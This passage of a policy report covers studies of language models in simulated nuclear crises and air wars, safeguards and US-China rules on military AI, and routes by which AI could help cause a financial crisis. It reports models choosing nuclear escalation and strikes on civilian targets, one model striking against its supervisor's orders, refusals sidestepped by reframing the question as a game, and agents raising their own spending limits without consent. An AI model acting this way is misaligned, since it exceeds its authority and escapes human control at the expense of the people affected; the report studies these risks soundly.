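| Reached "strategic nuclear threat" or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

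The wins exclude games between copies of the same model. The percentages in the last three rows are out of 14 appearances per model, so 7% means once and 14% means twice.

No model chose one of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. Nuclear threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

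At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4's signals matched its actions. At the highest levels, 60% of its actions went further than it had signaled.

GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between games with and without a deadline. In a typical game without one, the furthest it went was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it usually went at least as far as threatening to destroy cities. When it was behind on the final turn of a contest over mining rights, it chose a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won the game. It also played a copy of itself for 40 turns with no deadline, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

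### How the rules affected the counts

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and they caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised both choices to an all-out attack. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once in the tournament, on the fourth turn of a game.

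Accidents also made honest players look deceptive. GPT-5.2 had announced the campaign of tactical strikes before choosing it, but its opponent saw a far larger attack than the one announced. The instructions prompted models to consider explaining accidents in their public statements, but none explicitly did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Failing to explain an accident would be dangerous in a real crisis, although it may have been good tactics in this game.

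Payne found that at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or higher in 95% of games, but this figure is an upper limit on how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Two of the higher steps are a threat against major cities and a final warning, so a model could cross this threshold without firing a weapon. The count also includes actions that accidents had moved to a higher step. There is little evidence on how opponents reacted to actions at this level. Payne's appendix lists only 28 turns that an opponent could still answer. Opponents de-escalated after four of them (14%), though the main text gives 18%.

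The scoring rewarded escalation. A concession would normally lose territory, and the victory conditions did not count deaths. An all-out attack ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn. In the scenario where Gemini 3 Flash chose strategic nuclear war, players also read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Because Gemini roughly followed this advice, its choice is weak evidence of what it would do under neutral instructions.

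But all three models played under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the differences between them. Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened cities but never launched an all-out attack.

The evidence that deadlines matter comes from very few games. GPT-5.2 won six and lost six of its 12 games against other models, and it lost all four of the open-ended ones. If its losses had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of this would be 15/495, or about 3%. This is suggestive, but Payne made many comparisons, and a few would probably look striking by chance. The deadline games also used different scenarios, some with higher stakes, such as the overthrow of the player's government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, but he thinks the deadline is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across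 scenarios.

### Attacks on civilians and decisions to invade

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the 2024 design by Rivera and co-authors to test whether models would attack civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulated air conflicts between six countries over 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30, half of which were strikes. Five of the strikes were on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and would appear to violate the laws of war.

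Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. On average, Llama 3.1 chose 3.5 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 0.9. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so random choices would include about 42 attacks on civilian targets. The models chose far fewer, but a lawful commander would have to avoid all such attacks. Drinkall's simulations had no human players, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better.

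The strikes also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall used UCDP's records of past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths from each type of strike. For strikes on civilian targets and on sites with both civilian and military uses, the average rose from 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one or two turns would not have shown this increase.

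In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini directly, rather than through a game, to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order a military intervention. The five scenarios included a preemptive war and a humanitarian intervention. In each, Chupilkin varied seven factors, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths, and ran every combination 100 times, which produced 64,000 answers with an average rating of 35.

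| Change in the scenario | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +26 |
| Chance of victory at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +23 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −9 |
| At least 10,000 deaths among the invading troops instead of at most 1,000 | −8 |
| Loss of at least 5% of national output instead of at most 2% | −7 |
| At least 10,000 civilian deaths instead of at most 5,000 | −6 |

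Chupilkin concludes that harms such as civilian deaths matter less to the model than public support and victory. But this comparison depends on the values he chose for each factor. If he had compared 500 civilian deaths with 500,000, the score might have changed much more.

He then ran one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, on four more models. Average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose score fell when victory became more likely. Elbaum and Panter report that in another test, by Benjamin Jensen and co-authors, Claude Sonnet 3.5 escalated far less than a small Llama model. How aggressive a model looks may therefore depend on the test, so a ranking from a single scenario is a poor basis for choosing a model to give military advice.

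### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter repeated the version of the 2024 wargame that began without an incident, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. In other runs, they added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each setup ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
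|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, although there had been only about six across the ten original simulations. The countries still escalated over time with this instruction, reaching an average score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 in the original version.

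Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that the escalation in such games is not fixed, but they tested only one small model, which is a narrow basis for their conclusion. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well. If a few words can halve a model's escalation, a few others could presumably increase it, so whoever writes the instructions has a lot of influence.

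### Tests on newer models

Xu and co-authors tested 12 models in 2025, including o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, the models showed risks similar to those in the 2024 wargame, and stronger reasoning did not remove them. In some simulations, a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

Researchers were still developing new tests in August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control as well as escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) puts nine models in the same crisis game and changes only the language of the instructions. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in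 an academic game. Refusing the direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model would never recommend a strike. However, only one side in this game has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game, so the choice is much easier than in a real crisis.

### Do the results matter outside the game?

A sceptic could say that the models were playing to win a game in which nobody dies. Drinkall cites a 2021 hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human and ethical consequences. If Emery is right, some of the escalation in these studies comes from the wargame format and could occur with any player. This is a strong objection to using Payne's percentages to predict how often a model would recommend a real nuclear strike.

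A second objection is that no state lets a chatbot decide whether to go to war. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But a model that only advises can still influence the decision, since people often accept a machine's wrong answer. If an officer asks for five responses to a blockade and all five involve force, the officer still makes the choice, but might never consider a small concession that could have ended the crisis. Payne's models never chose a concession, although nobody has shown that they would leave concessions out of ordinary advice.

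The effect of framing is harder to dismiss because every real request frames the situation somehow. One officer might write that the enemy will attack within 12 hours, and another that an attack is possible. If models respond to such differences as strongly as they seem to in the experiments, two headquarters with the same intelligence could receive opposite recommendations. Human advisers are also sensitive to wording, so the problem is worse with AI only if models are more sensitive or if many staffs rely on the same model.

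Repeating the experiments more times would not resolve all of these objections. The 64,000 answers in Chupilkin's study give precise averages for five scenarios, but they provide little evidence about any other scenario.

### What a better test would need

A better test would have human experts play the game under the same rules as the models. Researchers would add a deadline to a random half of the games and change nothing else. Some scenarios would let a well-timed concession succeed, and the scoring would count lives as well as territory. The results would report each model's choices separately from any changes that accidents made to them.

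The test would also need more games than Payne's 21, which covered three models and seven scenarios. Suppose a model uses nuclear weapons in half of the games with a deadline and in a quarter of those without. Researchers would need about 58 games of each kind, or 116 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

For military use, the most informative experiment would put officers in charge and have the model advise a random half of them. Researchers could then compare how often each group escalated and whether the advised officers considered fewer peaceful options. They would need to test the system with the same instructions, documents and settings that a headquarters would use, because even changing the temperature setting made a large difference in Elbaum and Panter's experiment.

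## What safeguards are meant to keep AI from starting a war?

Armed forces can check a report before they believe it, require a person to approve the response, and warn the other side when something goes wrong. Most of the rules governments have agreed on so far concern human approval, and few are legally binding.

### Confirmation by independent sources

Missile-warning computers produced false reports of attacks long before language models existed. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario entered the live system at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter jets took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar operators, none of whom had detected a missile.

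On 3 June 1980, displays at US command posts again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the sensors had detected nothing. The cause was a failed 46-cent computer chip, which set off another false alarm three days later.

The sensors were right both times. The errors arose in the computers that processed and displayed the data, and officers found the errors by checking the sensor data without relying on those computers. A language model that summarises intelligence also processes evidence before people see it, so someone has to read the original documents.

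On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system wrongly reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Soviet radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. The satellite had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

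The US military tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, and a radar detects radio waves that bounce off the missile. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from the satellite but not from the radar. But confirmation takes time, because a ground radar can't detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon.

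If each of two sources is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and a share *s* of those errors is common to both, the chance that both are wrong is roughly

s × e + ((1 − s) × e)<sup>2</sup>

Suppose each source is wrong 1 time in 100. If their errors are independent (*s* = 0), both are wrong 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of the errors are shared, as might happen when one language model reads both sources, the probability that both are wrong is 0.001 + 0.009<sup>2</sup>, or about 11 in 10,000. Cutting each source's separate errors tenfold would lower this only to about 10 in 10,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared errors. Adding a second reader who uses no AI, or at least a different model, may therefore reduce the risk more than switching to a better model.

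Requiring confirmation also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If two sensors each independently miss 1 real attack in 20, a system that needs both to detect an attack will miss almost 1 in 10. A commander can reduce this risk by taking reversible precautions when one source reports an attack and requiring a second source only before using force. This works only when there is time to wait for the second source.

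Labels on AI-written intelligence would help readers judge whether two sources are independent. US intelligence directives already require analysts to cite their sources and describe how reliable they are. A useful label would also show which sentences a model wrote, which model it was and which documents it was given. An officer who saw the same model named on two reports would know not to count them as two confirmations. But a label disappears when someone retypes a sentence into a briefing, and officers will ignore labels if every report carries one. Labels would do more good if they triggered a rule, such as one against boarding a ship until a person has read the original evidence.

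### What the rules on human control require

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It is usually taken to mean that a person must have enough information to judge what a machine is about to do, enough time to think, and the authority to stop it. States have not agreed on an exact standard, and the US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

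| Date | Rule or statement | Support | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | US Directive 3000.09: weapons must allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force | The Pentagon | Binding within the department, which can change or waive it |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | None; a political statement |
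| 23 December 2024 | US defence act: AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision | Congress and the president | A statement of policy, without penalties |
| Late 2025 | UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command | In committee, 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstentions | A recommendation |
| 5 February 2026 | Declaration of the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain | 35 of 85 countries present | None |
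| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi: humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | United States and China, according to a US official | None; oral |

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It excludes cyber capabilities, and because it concerns weapons, it does not govern a chatbot that writes intelligence reports. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and to submit yearly reports on autonomous weapons, but these laws do not give Congress a veto.

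Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement as the US military adopts AI. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

Biden and Xi endorsed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) described their accord more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the accord, software could still detect a supposed attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by The Straits Times, saw signs that the United States and China were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans in control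 of all actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out.

Support from the strongest military powers is weak. The United States and Russia voted against the UN resolution. The Spanish summit's declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for testing and training. Neither the United States nor China signed it, though the United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

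The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi covers more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are unclear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention the military. Bessent said at one point that humans should take part in *any* military decision that AI makes, and at another that AI should not be autonomous in *major* military actions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments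 still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

### Why a human approver may not be a real check

An officer's signature would satisfy many of these rules, but it protects nobody if the officer had no realistic chance to refuse. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that some Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, these officers formally approved strikes that they had little time to check.

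More time would not help an officer who sees only a summary by the system that made the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, adds to the problem. Officers also have an incentive to accept warnings, because they may lose a ship and a career if they reject a true one but can blame the software if they approve a false one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people.

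Armed forces could test whether human approval of AI recommendations catches errors. Airport security agencies insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could mix 100 false recommendations into its exercises in the same way. If officers approved 95 of them, they would be stopping only one error in 20. A directive that set a minimum rejection rate for these false recommendations would be more useful than one that only required an officer's signature.

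### Company limits and the Anthropic dispute

AI companies can also limit what armed forces do with their models. Anthropic's Claude models were already in use on classified US government networks when the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

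In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to seek the right to "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic would not give up its two limits and let a 27 February deadline pass. That day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure that normally protects the government from suppliers an enemy could exploit.

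Pentagon officials said that they had no interest in either use and that the law already protected Americans from mass surveillance. They objected mainly on principle, arguing that an elected government should decide how its forces fight and that a commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier would object.

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a person, and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous weapons more reliable.

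The company sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. The contract language OpenAI published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy.

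The Pentagon is right that a private company is an odd choice to set rules of war, since voters didn't choose its managers and it can change its terms. But Anthropic's point about reliability is a technical judgement from people who know the product well, and it would be just as relevant if the government had the final word. The dispute matters less for preventing an accidental war than the attention it received suggests. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped an analyst from putting a chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship into a report. An army can also switch to another supplier, or to a model it can download and run without the developer's permission.

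### Agreements to talk

A country's internal checks do not help a rival government interpret something alarming it has just seen. The US and Soviet navies had this problem in the 1960s, when their ships and aircraft regularly harassed one another. On 25 May 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's vessels. Naval officers met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

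Serious incidents became less common after the agreement, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a "quiet success" in 1985. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have or end deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Similar rules for AI could forbid behaviour that looks like the start of an attack, such as an AI agent probing a nuclear command network. These rules would be harder to apply because the owner of an AI agent may be unknown, whereas a captain can see which ship is too close.

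Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed rules of this kind in September 2026. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her rule would still permit attacks ordered by a person. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wanted additional protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same term for different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times.

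The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on communication, though from a low starting point. People who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed US worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Interest revived in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

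On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day, in nearly identical words that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduced. Progress since then has been modest:

- On 2 and 3 November, defence officials from both countries met in Washington to discuss crisis communications.
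- On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.
- On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.
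- From 18 to 20 November, a maritime working group met in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters.
- On 20 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

A separate military memorandum on preventing accidents was also unfinished. On 3 December, the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described slow progress and differing views within the US administration.

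For the AI channel to work, each government must first learn of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree when to notify each other. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an incident affected nuclear command, Sisson wanted the message to reach both leaders quickly.

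Such a channel might not cover a purely military error, so Jiang also proposed a dedicated military hotline. A government could use it to explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer US calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials will not communicate until their top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Automated systems could act and respond to each other many times in that period.

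Even if someone answers, they may not believe the attack was an accident, because a government that had attacked on purpose would make the same claim. An apology would be much more convincing if the caller also did something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting the system down at once or revealing which other networks it had entered. The two militaries could agree on such steps in advance and practise them.

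### Why compliance is hard to verify

Nuclear treaties often limited objects that inspectors could count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Two drones may be identical except for software that lets one of them fire without approval, and a technician could install that software an hour after the inspectors left. Private companies also develop much of the technology, which changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate.

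Some promises are still partly verifiable, as these examples suggest.

| Promise | What a rival could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A person must act before a nuclear launch | A demonstration of the keys and switches | Advice from software, or a secret way around the switches |
| People approve certain cyberattacks | Approval records, opened after an incident | Attacks that nobody recorded |
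| Limits on very large military models | Power use and chips at large data centres | Smaller models, and what the chips are computing |
| Notification of serious incidents | Whether warnings match what the rival observed itself | Incidents that stayed inside one country |

No army wants to show a rival its approval records, because they reveal how it plans operations. It could instead hand over a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone edits them. After an incident, the army could show the rival the relevant record. The rival could then confirm that nobody had altered it since the army handed over the fingerprint, but not that the original entry was true.

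Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI and that confidence-building measures could come first. These reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without requiring countries to give up weapons. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Global Times that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Because such measures require so little, countries can accept them more easily, but can also abandon them more easily in a crisis.

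### Would restraint cost a military advantage?

Critics of restraint argue that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Liao told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. The US and Chinese governments also doubt each other's motives. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see US proposals for limits as "a trap".

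The usual reply is that speed also makes an unwanted war more likely. Suppose two rivals face a 1% chance of war each year, and each would have a 50% chance of losing. If only one delegates decisions to AI, its chance of winning rises to 60%. Each side that delegates also raises the yearly chance of war by 0.1 percentage points. These invented figures give the following yearly chances that a state will fight and lose a war.

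| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human approval | 0.50% | 0.66% |
| State delegates | 0.44% | 0.60% |

Each state does better by delegating, whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had delegated. Both would gain from an agreement not to delegate, but each would be tempted to break it, so verification matters a great deal. If each side's delegation instead added 0.3 percentage points to the chance of war, a state that delegated alone would raise its own risk of defeat from 0.50% to 0.52%. If its rival had already delegated, delegating too would raise the risk from 0.78% to 0.80%. Each state would then do better to keep human approval, even without an agreement. The two choices carry the same risk of defeat when each side's delegation adds 0.25 points. The calculation ignores the harm a state suffers in a war it wins.

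The right safeguard also depends on the decision. A ship under missile attack may have to fire automatically, and Directive 3000.09 allows such defences. A state with missile submarines gives up little by requiring a person to decide on nuclear retaliation, because the submarines are hard to find and could respond hours or days after an attack. For operations between these extremes, nobody has measured how much delegating decisions to AI raises the risk of war. Liao pointed out that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

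## How could AI bring on a financial crisis?

A financial crisis can happen without anyone wanting it, whereas a war usually begins with a government's decision to fight. AI could contribute to a crisis by leading many investors to sell, or many depositors to withdraw their money, at the same time. Even if AI systems did nothing, the heavy borrowing by companies to build data centres could contribute too. Most falls in asset prices do little lasting harm, so any of these would cause a crisis only if the losses spread to banks, jobs and production.

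### What turns a fall in prices into a crisis

Between March 2000 and October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value, but the US recession of 2001 was mild and few banks failed. US house prices fell much less after 2006, by between a quarter and a third depending on the index, yet the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed. The fall in house prices did more damage mostly because of who had borrowed. Many holders of technology shares had used their own money, whereas homebuyers had borrowed most of the price of their houses, and the banks and funds that held these loans had themselves borrowed, often for only days or weeks at a time.

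The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, looks for such weaknesses twice a year. The May 2026 edition of its *Financial Stability Report* covers four: high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding risks. A funding risk is the danger that lenders or depositors will want their money back before the borrower can sell its assets at a reasonable price.

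Together, these weaknesses can spread a loss from markets to the rest of the economy. High prices can fall a long way, and leverage and short-term loans then force investors to sell. If banks lose enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), they lend less. Businesses that can't borrow then cut investment and jobs.

British pension funds went through the first part of this in September 2022. The government had announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the price of its bonds fell. Many pension funds had borrowed against these bonds, so they needed cash and sold bonds to get it. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds in just over two weeks, and the forced selling stopped before it could damage the wider economy.

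Most flash crashes end before lenders react. On 7 October 2016, sterling lost about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and regained much of it within minutes. In the crash of 6 May 2010, most shares had returned to normal prices well before the market closed. Many lenders check the value of a borrower's assets at the end of the day, so few borrowers have to sell if prices have recovered by then. Buyers also have good reason to return when nothing has changed at the companies whose shares fell. A flash crash just before the close, in a week when banks were already in trouble, would probably be more dangerous.

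### Many traders selling at once

The danger of correlated behaviour can be calculated. Suppose each of *N* traders places a net order each day, positive for buying and negative for selling, with an average of zero. The usual size of one trader's order is σ (sigma), its standard deviation. The correlation between any two traders is ρ (rho), which is 0 if their orders are unrelated and 1 if they always do the same. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

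Nσ<sup>2</sup> × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The 1 in the brackets stands for each trader's own variation, and (N − 1)ρ stands for the variation the trader shares with the others. The table assumes 100 traders and a σ of $1 million. The last column also assumes that the totals follow a bell curve and that other buyers can absorb net sales of up to $30 million a day.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of total orders | Days on which sales exceed $30 million |
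|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | $24 million | 11% |
| 0.3 | $55 million | 29% |
| 1 | $100 million | 38% |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between two traders, makes an overload about 80 times as common. Adding more traders doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 of them, the standard deviation is $100 million if they act independently but about $5.5 billion at a correlation of 0.3.

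Something like this happened in August 2007 to quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose shares. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and selling those that had done well. It lost about 7% from 7 to 9 August and gained about 6% on 10 August. With the leverage they considered typical, the three-day loss would have been about 27%. The S&P 500 index rose on the first two of those days, so an ordinary investor would not have noticed the problem at first.

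Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund had sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds cut their positions too. A Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week and received $3 billion in new money. The funds had developed their models separately and kept them secret, but they had studied much the same data. The evidence is indirect because the explanation rests on a simulation, but the explanation fits both the sudden losses and the quick recovery.

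In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Fed governor Michael Barr warned that traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways. One flaw or piece of manipulated data could then affect them all, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported. The International Monetary Fund found in October 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds (ETFs) replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed stock ETFs took more than a year. Frequent trading gives funds more chances to sell at the same time, though it doesn't show that they will.

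The losses in 2007 stayed mostly within one group of funds. Similar selling of government bonds could do more damage, because many firms borrow against them. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November 2026 report, hedge fund leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for most of it. If those funds had to sell, the banks that lend to them could lose money too.

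There are good reasons to think this danger is still small. Barr said that, as far as he knew, firms were not yet using generative AI to trade autonomously at scale. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Two firms can also give the same model different goals, so one may buy what the other sells. If a share is overpriced, faster selling may help by giving the price less time to climb further above its proper value.

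### A faulty program at one firm

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had missed one of the firm's eight servers when installing new software. On that server, new orders activated an old function that kept buying and selling because it no longer recorded when an order was complete. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades.

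Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers started running the old function too.

A group of investors rescued Knight within a week, and a competitor later took it over. There was no crisis, because Knight's losses fell mainly on its own shareholders and its customers could send their orders to other brokers. For one firm's error to bring on a crisis, many lenders would have to depend on that firm, or many firms would have to run the same faulty software.

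AI agents could make such errors harder to contain if they can change their own limits. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets from the payments company Circle. Nine could raise their own spending limits without a person's consent, according to *Bankansturm in Minuten?* from BTC-ECHO, a German site that covers cryptocurrencies. A bank's trading system should have stronger controls than these wallets, but the bank could face the same risk if it relies on an agent to obey a written limit.

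### False news

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers using the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported that explosions had hit the White House and President Obama was injured. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1% within about three minutes, a paper loss of roughly $136 billion. The Associated Press denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. Trading programs that scan headlines probably contributed to the fall, although people were selling too.

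In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on the same network. The S&P 500 dipped about 0.3% and soon recovered. Both stories were easy to disprove because reporters were working near each building.

A false story about a bank is more dangerous because depositors can make it true by acting on it. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years but promises to repay depositors whenever they ask. If enough of them believe a rumour and withdraw their money, the bank has to sell its assets cheaply, and those losses can ruin a sound bank within a day. A denial is also less convincing, since a failing bank would issue one too. A forger could use AI to create thousands of fake customers complaining that they can't get their money.

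Deposit insurance considerably reduces this danger. In the United States, it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households would lose nothing by ignoring the rumour. Companies with balances above that limit would still have reason to worry.

### Bank runs in minutes

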